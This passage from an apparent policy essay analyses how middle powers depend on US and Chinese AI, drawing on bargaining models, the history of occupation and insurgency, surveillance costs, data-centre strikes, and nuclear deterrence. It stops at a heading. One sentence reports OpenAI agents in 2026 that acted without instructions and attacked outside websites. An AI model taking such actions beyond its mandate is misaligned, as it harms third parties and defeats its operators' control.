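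But Caffarra's alternative would still leave Europe dependent on foreign companies. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so if Europe built its industry on them, it would rely on Chinese companies to keep publishing new ones. She also wants Europe to build its own computing infrastructure, but that would take years and would still use Nvidia's chips at first.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) and ECFR prefer that middle powers pool their resources. Brookings accepts that none of them can match the United States or China alone, but argues that together they can preserve a meaningful choice between the two. ECFR wants a club of middle powers to bet on cheaper routes to advanced AI, such as new methods for robotics, instead of copying American developers on a fraction of their budget. It also wants the club to offer its models to poorer countries, which could then bargain harder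 with the United States and China. The club could be useful without ever reaching the frontier, because even a slightly inferior third supplier could greatly reduce the harm from losing the other two.

The three approaches are easier to combine than the argument suggests. A manufacturer could use an American model and still insist on keeping its data in a form another model could read. In the bargaining example, a factory that kept its outside option at 35 after integrating would get 57.5, nearly as much as before. Governments could require such portability by law and buy some of the AI they use themselves from a joint supplier to keep it in business.

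### Four possible worlds

The right mixture depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes four scenarios, based on how fast the frontier moves and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheaper alternatives such as open-weight models.

| Progress | Gap | Scenario | What makes sense for a dependent state |
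|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Chokepoint World | Hold something the United States needs, and use it to secure access |
| Slow | Large | Tiered Access | Negotiate a place in the upper tier, and use the time to build a joint alternative |
| Fast | Small | Transform or Die | Put cheap models to work quickly, and help workers and firms adapt |
| Slow | Small | Adopt for Advantage | Spread AI through the economy, and switch suppliers whenever it pays |

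In Chokepoint World, the dangerous scenario, a few American developers build systems that nobody can copy and learn to prevent distillation, and the US government restricts access to the most powerful models. Winter-Levy and his co-authors advise some middle powers to find a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. They think this leverage would be valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in the worst ones.

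That advice seems right, but fast progress might let the leader gain a decisive advantage before a refusal to sell new machines had any effect. But a leader whose progress depended on ever more chips would quickly feel the loss of new supplies. If progress were fast, leverage over finished chips and memory would therefore keep its value much better than leverage over the machines that make them.

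A country can also be in several of these worlds at once. In 2026 open-weight models were only a few months behind the best models on most tasks, so a government that uses AI to draft letters should adopt it and compare suppliers. The gap was wider for some kinds of hacking, so the country's cyber defenders already had reason to act as if they were in Chokepoint World.

### If the leaders learn to make the inputs

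AI may weaken dependent states' supply-chain leverage by helping AI leaders make what they now import. Reed (2026), in an interview with Leicht, notes that the United States would have an incentive to re-industrialise and cut out its partners. The Netherlands would therefore be taking a serious risk if it relied on ASML's role in chipmaking to keep it safe in 2045.

The change would probably not be immediate. Suppose that copying ASML's scanner took ten years, six for design and analysis and four for building and testing. AI that did the design and analysis instantly would still leave four years of work, because somebody has to polish the mirrors, run the machine and find out why it fails. Robots could shorten those four years, but the leader would have to build the robots first. Raw materials are no more secure a source of bargaining power than machinery, since the leader could also build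 refineries.

The leverage might even grow during those years. The harm from a refusal is roughly the loss per year multiplied by the number of years until a replacement is ready. If AI cut the wait from ten years to four but made each year's supply of chips three times as valuable, a refusal would do 20% more damage than before. The holder would lose its bargaining power only later, when the leader could replace the input in a few months.

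A state that expects to lose its bargaining power has a reason to bargain early. It should not accept a promise of future access in return, because the leader will have no need to keep that promise once it can do without the state. It should ask for things that keep some value, such as a large stock of chips on its own territory, ownership of data centres, training for its engineers, or a copy of a model that it can run without permission. These will all become dated as AI advances, but a state that has them can at least refuse a demand and keep its hospitals running.

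## Does AI make coercion cheaper and resistance harder?

A dependent state that refuses a demand and manages without its supplier's AI may still have to face that supplier's army. Using an army against a distant people has usually been expensive and has often failed, which is one reason earlier dominant powers eventually gave up control. AI could change both how much it costs to use force and how likely it is to succeed.

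### Why strong states lose wars

France lost Algeria and the United States lost in Vietnam to opponents with far fewer soldiers and worse weapons. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), by the political scientist Andrew Mack, attributes such defeats to unequal stakes. Invasion unites the invaded people and makes them willing to bear heavy losses. The invader's survival is not in danger, so its government must weigh the war against its other goals. Without a quick victory, divisions at home grow until the government withdraws.

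Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, doubts that unequal stakes are enough to explain why weak sides beat strong ones, because a great power can convince itself that a distant war is vital. He argues that strategy matters more. A direct approach targets the enemy's army, while an indirect one targets its will to fight, as when a weak side wages guerrilla war or a strong side attacks civilians. The stronger side usually wins quickly if both use the same approach, but if their approaches differ, the war drags on, which favours the weaker side.

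He tested this on wars since 1800 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other. He measures power by multiplying population by the size of the armed forces, then halves the stronger side's figure because it usually has commitments elsewhere. Even after this adjustment, the United States and its allies were about 53 times as powerful as North Vietnam. The strong side won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, and the weak side won 63% of those in which they used different approaches.

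Arreguín-Toft's later book of the same title shows that the weak side's success rate also rose steadily. The table's last column gives the rate expected if the mix of approaches had changed but the odds for each combination had stayed constant.

| Period | Wars won by the weak side | Wars with different approaches | Expected wins for the weak side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 11.8% | 5.9% | 26% |
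| 1850–99 | 20.5% | 10.1% | 28% |
| 1900–49 | 34.9% | 16.1% | 30% |
| 1950–99 | 51.2% | 22.2% | 33% |

The change in approaches accounts for only about six percentage points of the 39-point rise. Strategy may explain who wins a given war, but something else must explain most of the trend. The 63% figure is also uncertain, because only about 22 of the wars involved different approaches and Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong.

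Lyall and Wilson argue in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) that states began losing to insurgents more often because their armies came to rely on vehicles. Soldiers who had once lived among local people, and learned from them who the insurgents were, lost that contact. MacDonald argues in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion* (2013) that the main change was in the politics around the fighting rather than the fighting itself, because nineteenth-century colonial rulers had advantages that later governments lacked. Other possible explanations include nationalism, the spread of modern rifles, and the superpowers' arming of each other's enemies during the Cold War.

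AI's effect depends on why strong armies lose to weaker opponents. If they lose because they can't tell fighters from civilians, better surveillance could reverse the trend. If they lose because people no longer accept foreign rule, surveillance would help much less. If they lose because a rival great power supplies their opponents, the outcome would depend mostly on whether the United States and China are on the same side.

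### Does conquering a modern economy pay?

A victory is also worth less if the winner can't profit from the country afterwards. Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, studies occupations of industrial societies, including Germany's in both world wars, Japan's empire and the Soviet Union's control of eastern Europe. He finds that a ruthless invader can profit from such a society by repressing opposition and forcing people to cooperate. He also thinks modernisation makes conquest more profitable.

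Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, criticises Liberman for including only countries that the invader controlled well enough to try to exploit, which leaves out those that fought too hard. The sample includes France, which fell to Germany in six weeks in 1940, but not Britain. The Soviet empire, Liberman's only case from after 1945, probably lost money. Brooks cites an estimate that it cost as much as 3% of Soviet output in 1980, and a report that subsidies to the eastern European allies were still $17 billion a year in 1988.

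Brooks also argues that advanced economies have become harder to exploit. Their companies spread production across several countries, depend on alliances with foreign firms, can easily invest elsewhere, and rely on what their employees know. An army that captured ASML's factory, for example, would still need mirrors from Germany and light sources from California. It would also need the company's engineers, who might leave or work badly on purpose.

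Brooks's argument is the more convincing one for today's AI supply chain, but AI could weaken it. If machines did most of the work, a conqueror would no longer need the engineers' cooperation, and more of a country's value would lie in its land, minerals and electricity, which can't emigrate as engineers can. But a state with such cheap labour at home would have less use for foreign factories, and buying minerals is usually cheaper than fighting for them.

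### Fighting with fewer soldiers

In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade reported that it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only flying drones and ground robots. People still control most of these machines, although software can guide some drones to their targets when the enemy jams the radio link. Ukraine was building millions of drones a year by then but was still badly short of infantry to hold its lines.

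*Ghost in the Machine* (2025) doubts that machines can replace soldiers in a major war, because equally advanced states fighting for survival would each escalate until only large numbers of people could settle the outcome. This is a good reason to doubt predictions of a bloodless war between the United States and China. It is less relevant to a war between a dominant coalition and a state that rents its AI from it, because the two sides would not be equally advanced.

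If machines did replace soldiers in such a war, the invader could stay longer. Suppose a government withdraws once the political damage from a war reaches some limit. If its soldiers' deaths cause 80% of that damage each year and machines prevent all of them, it can stay five times as long, but only twice as long if deaths cause half.

The last years of the American war in Afghanistan suggest that being able to stay in a country isn't enough to control it. From 2015 to 2020, fewer than 25 American service members died there each year, which let the United States stay longer. But it didn't defeat the Taliban, and it couldn't build a government that Afghans would fight for. The Afghan government collapsed in August 2021 as American forces left.

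### Running an occupied country

Around 1900, about a thousand senior British officials could govern some 300 million people in India only because Indians did most of the tax collection, record-keeping and policing. An occupier has a serious problem when local people refuse such work. In 1942 Norway's pro-German government set up a new teachers' union and wanted teachers to teach its ideology. Most teachers rejected the union. The government arrested about a thousand of them and sent hundreds to labour in the Arctic, but eventually gave up.

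AI already does some of the work that occupiers used to need local people for. American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan hired thousands of local interpreters, whom insurgents often threatened or killed. Software can now translate many routine conversations, sort documents and process applications. But no occupier has yet replaced a country's civil service with AI.

A future occupier might use AI agents to assess taxes, issue permits and teach lessons. It would not need teachers to cooperate, as the occupiers of Norway did, though parents could still keep their children at home. It would still need people to collect money from those who refused to pay and to repair power lines that saboteurs cut. AI will replace clerks much sooner than police officers and electricians, whose work requires reliable robots. Liberman's argument may apply more strongly to an economy that runs on a few central AI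 systems, because an invader would have to seize fewer things to control it.

### The cost of surveillance

The East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and many more informers in 1989 to watch 16 million people, and it couldn't listen to everyone. If each person in a country of 10 million spoke on the phone for an hour a day, hearing every call would take 1.25 million people working eight-hour shifts. Software could transcribe all of it for about $1.3 billion a year at $0.006 a minute, the price OpenAI charged for its Whisper transcription service in 2023. Having a cheap model read the transcripts would cost relatively little.

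An occupier can know what people said without knowing who is dangerous. Suppose 10,000 of those 10 million people are resisters, and an AI system correctly classifies 99% of both resisters and non-resisters. It will flag 9,900 resisters and 99,900 innocent people, so only about 9% of its suspects will be resisters. Arresting all of them would give many families a reason to join the resistance. If the system wrongly flagged only one in a thousand innocent people, about half the suspects would be resisters, and a second check could narrow the list further.

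China's surveillance of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang is the most extensive real example. Police there combined cameras, checkpoints and phone data in a central system that picked out people to investigate. But the authorities also advertised roughly 100,000 security jobs in a single year and sent officials to stay in people's homes. The technology let them watch far more people without reducing the staff they needed. AI that can read and assess the collected data might reduce the number of analysts, though the police would still have to make the arrests.

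Cheap surveillance is probably the most serious threat to guerrilla resistance. Mao compared guerrillas to fish and the people to the sea, and Arreguín-Toft notes that a government can defeat them by making the sea transparent or by removing the people. In the nineteenth century, the Russian army cut down much of Chechnya's forest because fighters were hiding in it. An occupier that could track every phone and face might deny fighters the cover of a crowded city without such visible destruction, and so provoke less opposition at home and abroad.

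### Soldiers who refuse orders

In Peshawar in 1930, Indian soldiers of the Royal Garhwal Rifles refused to act against unarmed demonstrators. A large mutiny in the Royal Indian Navy in February 1946 helped convince British leaders that they could no longer rely on Indian forces to hold the country. A ruler that used machines instead would not have to worry about soldiers sympathizing with the people they were ordered to act against, and neither would someone trying to seize power at home.

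For now, the company that makes an AI model can refuse some government uses of it, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. But *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that OpenAI stepped in within hours of the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, and that by May the Pentagon had agreements with seven other technology companies for AI on its classified networks. A government can replace a company that refuses much faster than it can replace an army. Even Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance covered only Americans, so it would not have protected a dependent state's citizens.

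An automated army could still fail its commanders. It might act without instructions, as the OpenAI agents that attacked outside websites in 2026 did. A single software flaw might also disable thousands of identical machines at once, a risk that governments relying on soldiers rarely had to fear. A government with an automated army would therefore have reason to keep people in important positions, and some of those people could refuse orders.

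### What the weaker side gains

On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small commercial drones to knock out cameras and remotely operated machine guns on Israel's roughly $1 billion barrier around Gaza. Thousands of attackers then crossed it. Too few soldiers were nearby because the barrier had been built to reduce the number needed there. Israel then called up some 300,000 reservists.

Cheap drones can also make defence expensive. An Iranian Shahed drone costs about $35,000, while an American Patriot missile that can shoot it down costs about $4 million, more than 100 times as much. Defenders are developing cheaper methods, including small interceptor drones, so this ratio will probably shrink. Distance also offers less protection than it used to. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in lorries and used them to attack bomber bases up to 4,000 kilometres from the front. American officials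 estimated that the drones destroyed about ten aircraft.

However, the weaker side's weapons often depend on the stronger side's suppliers. Most of Ukraine's small drones have contained Chinese parts. Gupta points out that India needs French approval to make major changes to its Rafale fighters because France kept the source code. The supplier of a rented AI model could slow the service or substitute an older version during a battle, and the customer might never be able to prove it. The supplier's government can also restrict others' access to satellite images. In 2026, at the White House's request, the American company Planet Labs stopped releasing most images of Iran and the surrounding war zone.

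Hacking can give a poor country some power. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI. AI could give more states this ability, but the best American models are still well ahead at hacking, and American companies can use them to fix their own software first. A secret software flaw is also hard to use as a threat, because the attacker has to describe it to be believed, which reveals what the target needs to fix.

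These weapons seem better suited to making an occupation harder than to preventing a cut-off of AI services. A small state can use drones against troops on its territory, but it has much less chance of forcing an American company to restore access to a model.

### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked military and government targets across Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, as reported in Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. The next day, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which advises the data centre industry, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian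 drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones with separate power and cooling, so that the others can take over if one fails. The strikes disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once, which the design could not handle. Water from the fire suppression systems did further damage. Several large banks, two payments companies and the delivery app Careem reported disruptions.

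An early report, AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), described the disruption from the strikes as localised and limited, and AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions. But in mid-September AWS still could not restore its Bahrain facility and one of its Emirati zones, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reported that some customers had lost data permanently.

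Data centres are large and hard to hide, and AP notes that their fences, guards and cameras are there to stop intruders, not missiles. Iran, which had no nuclear weapons and was under heavy attack, put some out of action for more than six months. But Iran has a large arms industry and was within easy range of its targets, so most dependent states could not do the same.

The outage also did the most harm to people Iran was not fighting, including Emirati bank customers, while Amazon's other regions kept running. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work. AWS declined to comment, and an American military contractor told reporters that the more sensitive government data was stored only in facilities in the United States. Gulf governments have been spending billions to attract data centres, and Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare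 Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) describes the outage as a test of those ambitions. Hosting an AI power's computers may give a dependent state some leverage, but it also gives that power's enemies a reason to attack the dependent state.

### Could AI cancel nuclear retaliation?

A country with nuclear weapons can refuse the demands of a much stronger one as long as some of its weapons would survive an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore distinguishes two kinds of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat others with cyberweapons or drones but would still be deterred by nuclear weapons, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer be deterred by them.

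To get a strategic monopoly, a state would need some combination of four abilities: finding a rival's missile submarines, locating its truck-mounted missiles, shooting down whatever it launches, and disabling the system that relays its orders to fire. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might make the first three possible, and might also create deceptions that confuse a rival's leaders in a crisis.

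Almost complete success would not be enough. Suppose a rival has *N* missiles with one warhead each, the attacker destroys each before launch with probability *p*, and missile defences stop each of the others with probability *m*. If all these events are independent, the chance that nothing gets through is

[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)]<sup>*N*</sup>

The table gives this chance for a rival with 100 missiles.

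| Chance of destroying each missile before launch | No missile defence | Defence stops 50% | Defence stops 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | under 0.01% | 0.6% | 37% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 8% | 61% |
| 99% | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

An attacker that destroyed 99% of 100 missiles on the ground and at sea, and stopped 90% of the rest, would still have about a one in ten chance of losing at least one city. Against 200 missiles, the risk would be almost one in five. A great power can easily add missiles. By outside estimates, China roughly doubled its stock of warheads between 2019 and 2025, to about 600.

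Submarines are hard to find partly because they keep moving. A day after a sensor loses it, a submarine travelling at nine kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 150,000 square kilometres, which is larger than Greece. The attacker would have to follow every submarine at once. Mobile missile launchers are also hard to find. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and a later official survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any.

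In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think it is not at all clear that AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage. They cite Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who argued in 2025 that many demanding technical conditions would have to hold, and a forthcoming paper by Coates, who thinks that even sole possession of powerful AI would probably not be enough. Coates defines a decisive advantage as the ability to get one's way in every field indefinitely. A leader without that ability might still frighten a rival into major concessions.

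The opposing view has some historical support. For much of the Cold War, the United States could follow many Soviet submarines by their noise. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. AI could make those forces even easier to find by combining weak signals from thousands of sensors, which the crews hunting Iraq's Scud missiles in 1991 could not do. But the Soviet Union learned that its submarines were being tracked, partly from a spy in the US Navy, and built quieter ones. A rival can also use AI to design decoys and hide its launchers.

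An attack on the command system is the hardest possibility to dismiss, because the calculation above assumes that each missile survives or fails independently. If one cyberattack could stop the order to fire from reaching any of them, the number of missiles would hardly matter. Nuclear states have long prepared for a loss of contact. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister, and the Soviet Union built a system to pass on a launch order if its leaders were dead. The attacker also could not rehearse against the real system, so its leaders would be risking their cities on an untested plan. For the next decade or two, Winter-Levy, Lalwani and Coates seem more likely to be right, though much less would be certain if AI greatly sped up weapons research.

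### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might sabotage an AI project before they learn whether their missiles would survive. Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of such sabotage as a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A government that saw a rival's AI project coming close to dominance could first use secret cyberattacks to spoil the training of a model. If those failed, it could attack the data centres. Since every major power would know this, none would try to race ahead alone.

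Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this situation. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside those data centres.

One objection is that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project differs from nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an obvious attack, whereas a state that relied on sabotage would have to strike first, based on its own judgement that a rival's project had gone too far. AI companies release better models every few months, and no single release is an obvious point at which to start a war.

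Sabotage might also fail to stop the project for long. A developer can keep copies of its model in several places and move work to another site, as AWS's customers did. Training a frontier model needs far more specialised chips than running a bank's website, so losing a very large data centre would do more harm than the Gulf strikes did. But a rival would probably have to attack repeatedly, and each attack on American or Chinese soil would risk a wider war.

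The historical examples that Hendrycks and colleagues give are not encouraging for their proposal. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1940s, and American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack took place. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

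A threat can still influence a government that doubts it, since even a small chance of losing a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars is a reason for caution. But the threat may be carried out by mistake. Patell and Guest note that a government could attack because it believed a rival was about to gain an overwhelming advantage, even if no such advantage was possible. Experts disagree widely about the risk of such an attack, and Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. A government that expected to catch up soon would have good reason to wait, and its rival's promises not to use the advantage might reassure it further.

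Most dependent states have neither nuclear weapons nor a realistic way to sabotage a great power's AI projects. Japan, South Korea and most of Europe rely on American nuclear weapons, which deter China and Russia but would not protect them from American pressure. Against such states, subnuclear dominance would be enough to make resistance hopeless in a direct fight. The United States and China could each remain safe from the other's missiles and sabotage and still be free to coerce almost every other state.

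## Would dependent states accept the arrangement?

A coalition that could coerce almost every other state would still rather have their consent, because garrisons and threats have to be kept up every year, while a state that gains from an order needs much less watching. Several theories of international relations explain how a leader might win this consent, though their critics give reasons why it might amount to less than it seems.

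### Protection, order and self-restraint

In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger blamed the length of the Great Depression partly on the lack of a leading economy to keep buying other countries' goods and lending to their banks. Britain could no longer afford to do this, and the United States could but raised its tariffs instead. Kindleberger's idea became hegemonic stability theory, which holds that an international order is most stable when one state is strong enough to pay for public goods. Public goods, such as safe shipping lanes, benefit everyone whether or not they pay. In this theory, the leader pays because it gains so much from a working system, and others accept its lead because they gain too.

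Robert Keohane, who named the theory, argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that states can keep cooperating after their leader declines, because shared institutions help them see who is cheating. An objection John Conybeare made the same year matters more for AI. He pointed out that free trade isn't a public good, since a country can close its market to one partner and leave it open to the rest. A supplier can restrict access to a model in the same way. Cyber defence is partly a public good, because when a company uses AI to fix a flaw in a common program, everyone who installs the update is safer. But a leader that wants obedience gets little leverage from public goods, because it can't withhold them from a state that disobeys.

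David Lake's *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009) treats dominance as a contract in which the leader provides security and order, and subordinate states accept its right to give certain commands. Lake estimated American authority over other countries partly from the number of American troops stationed in them. He found that subordinates spent a smaller share of their income on defence, were more open to trade and joined American wars more often, as states would if they trusted their protector.

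Some dependent states would also cooperate if they were afraid. Foreign troops can defend a government or remove it, so the number of troops in a country doesn't show whether its government cooperates willingly or out of fear. And a government that consents may not represent its country. In 1965 more than 20,000 American troops landed in the Dominican Republic while rebels were trying to restore Juan Bosch, an elected president whom the army had overthrown. Later Dominican governments cooperated closely with Washington, but American force had helped determine who held office.

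John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) explains why a leading state might limit its own power. A state that has just won a great war knows that its advantage will fade, so it offers weaker states a say in the rules and promises not to dominate or abandon them. In return, they accept rules that will still favour the leading state after its power declines. His main example is the set of alliances and economic institutions that the United States built after 1945. An AI leader that followed this strategy would make its offer early. Stanford FSI likewise describes the American lead as a narrow and probably shrinking opportunity to shape how AI spreads.

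Critics doubt that those institutions restrained the United States when it mattered. In August 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold and put a 10% surcharge on imports, without consulting the allies who held the dollars. Realists such as Randall Schweller think the Soviet threat did more to restrain the United States, because it made allies too valuable to mistreat. If they are right, rivalry with China protects America's allies now. Forethought advises the allies to use this rivalry by helping the United States stay ahead of China and insisting on continued access to frontier AI and military technology in return. If the United States and China dominated jointly, the United States would lose this reason to treat its allies well.

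### When the benefits keep a state weak

Dependency theorists doubt that the weaker side benefits in the long run. The Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch argued around 1950 that exporters of raw materials fell behind because their goods lost value relative to the manufactured goods they imported. André Gunder Frank went further in the 1960s and claimed that trade with rich countries kept poor ones underdeveloped, because local elites profited from exports and had little reason to build new industries.

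Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* makes a similar argument about data centres. In much of Latin America, Africa and Asia, governments provide land and electricity while foreign firms keep the chips, models and knowledge. The article predicts that these countries will go on renting out low-value infrastructure for a decade or more.

South Korea and Taiwan are the best evidence against the general theory. Both were poor in 1960 and relied on American protection, and both became rich by selling to the United States. But both also protected local firms and pushed them to learn how to make goods they had been importing.

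Suppose access to the leader's AI is worth 100 a year to a state whose best alternative is worth 70. The leader can demand concessions worth up to 30 a year before the state would rather leave. If the leader asks for only 10 at first, the state is 20 a year better off by joining. The later terms depend on what has happened to the state's own industry.

| Situation | Value of access | Outside option | Most the leader can demand | What the state then keeps |
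|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Local industry has withered | 120 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Local industry has learned | 120 | 90 | 30 | 90 |

In the second row, a state that joined freely may end up with less than it could have had by staying out at the start, even though AI has become more useful. It still has no reason to leave. A government offered cheap access should therefore care more about whether its own engineers will learn anything than about the initial price.

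### What an AI bargain would contain

Leicht writes in his roadmap for middle powers that these states need to find a niche to share in AI-driven growth, and need access to the best foreign defences to stay safe. A full bargain would guarantee that access, let partners use the strongest models to fix their software before attackers exploit it, and give them some of the income.

The income is probably the hardest part for dependent states to get. In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed in principle that countries could tax part of the profits the largest multinationals earn from customers there. The treaty needed American ratification, and in January 2025 Trump declared the agreement had no force in the United States. Gulf states have instead sought a share of the profits by buying stakes in AI companies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to EnterpriseAM's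 *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). But each of Anthropic's Gulf investors holds less than 5% of the company, and most dependent states have no comparable fund.

In return, the leader would want its partners to keep rivals' equipment out of sensitive systems, stop smugglers, accept inspections and take its side in conflicts. Some governments may find these terms reasonable. A Chatham House paper, *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), recommends four approaches, including aligning with one of the two AI superpowers.

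### The deals of 2025 and 2026

The United Arab Emirates has the most favourable American export terms in the Gulf. In July 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, moved it into a group of close allies. Emirati government agencies can now buy advanced AI chips without a licence. So can G42 and its subsidiary Core42, the country's main AI computing companies, but their permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. BIS also expects the two firms to become American companies, by 10 April in the wording quoted in Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), but the rule doesn't define what becoming American means.

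The Emirates had already given a lot in exchange. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department cited the country's help during the war with Iran and its investments in the United States, which the department valued at over $1 trillion. Baker McKenzie also mentions the Emirates' commitment to enforcing export controls. G42 had also given up its ties to the Chinese company Huawei.

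| Partner | What it gets | How access can end |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies | Chips without a licence | A new American rule |
| G42 and Core42 | Chips without a licence | Automatically in April 2027, unless BIS extends it |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia's AI company | A licence, for up to 35,000 chips in 2025 | Revocation for a particular product or user |
| Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | No terms announced |

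American companies will operate the data centres that receive two-thirds of Qatar's chips, and the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor security and customer checks, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The quantities have grown quickly. Before 2025, the United States blocked large chip exports to the Gulf, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026).

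Through Pax Silica, the United States asks a wider group of partners to cooperate without guaranteeing them access to advanced chips in return. The programme, launched in 2025 to secure AI supply chains, held a signing ceremony in San Francisco on 15 November 2026. Its declaration commits signatories to protect sensitive technology from theft and illicit transfer and to set up working groups, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) reports that Singapore attended. The day after the ceremony, BIS announced that advanced chips for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil would need licences because of the risk of diversion to China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* describes an exception for US-headquartered companies that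 meet reporting requirements. A Singaporean firm may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor in Singapore can import without one.

Also on 16 November, the Commerce Department named the first 33 groups of companies in its AI Export Program. The groups will sell complete packages, from hardware and models to security and applications, and their deals will get priority for export licences, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the government to run the scheme as economic statecraft rather than merely approve sales that industry would make anyway. If officials follow that advice, the packages could offer partners better deals but also make it easier for the US government to pressure them.

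China makes a looser offer. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and Chinese companies publish open-weight models that users can keep running if relations with China worsen. France and the Emirates agreed in February 2025 to build a one-gigawatt data centre in France, with "data embassies" in both countries where each could keep its own systems, according to Just Security. The deal gives both countries a partner other than the United States and China, though the data centre will probably still run on American chips.

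Just Security finds that no formal agreements yet guarantee access. Without such agreements, the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access to Mythos in the cut-off of June 2026, while some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept theirs, as Constantin reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). The Just Security article suggests copying the International Energy Agency, whose members hold emergency oil reserves and act together when supplies fail. An AI reserve could consist of spare chips and stored models, but unlike oil, these would need replacing every few years.

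### Why a sincere promise may not last

If the United States promised its partners permanent access and fair treatment, they would still have difficulty trusting a country that may become far stronger than they are. Patell and Guest analyse a harder version of this problem, which is how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use an overwhelming AI advantage to threaten their survival, so that they would not attack first. Dependent allies have less to fear from invasion than these rivals do.

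The first difficulty, called the power shift problem, follows from the theory of shifting power that Robert Powell developed for wars. A promise binds an aggressive state only if the state would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain by exploiting its advantage. For example, the risk of losing a reputation worth 20 is enough to stop a state from breaking a promise to gain 15, but not if AI raises the gain to 150. The reputation may also lose value, because a state that has outgrown all the others needs their goodwill less.

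The type shift problem is that the people in charge may change, or want different things once they have more power. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival faces a probability *p* that a restrained government turns aggressive. The rival loses *L* if that happens and can prevent it by fighting now at a cost of *c*. It stays peaceful only if

*p* ≤ *c*/*L*

If war would cost 30 and domination 100, it tolerates a risk of up to 30%.

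Dependent allies are very unlikely to start a preventive war, but they can build alternatives, which is much cheaper. If subordination would lose an ally 20 times what full protection costs, the protection would be worth buying whenever the risk of subordination was above 5%. That risk accumulates over decades. If each of six American presidential elections had a 10% chance of producing a government that would abuse its partners' dependence, the chance of getting at least one would be 47%. Allies therefore have reason to diversify even if they completely trust the current president.

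### Which signals can allies believe?

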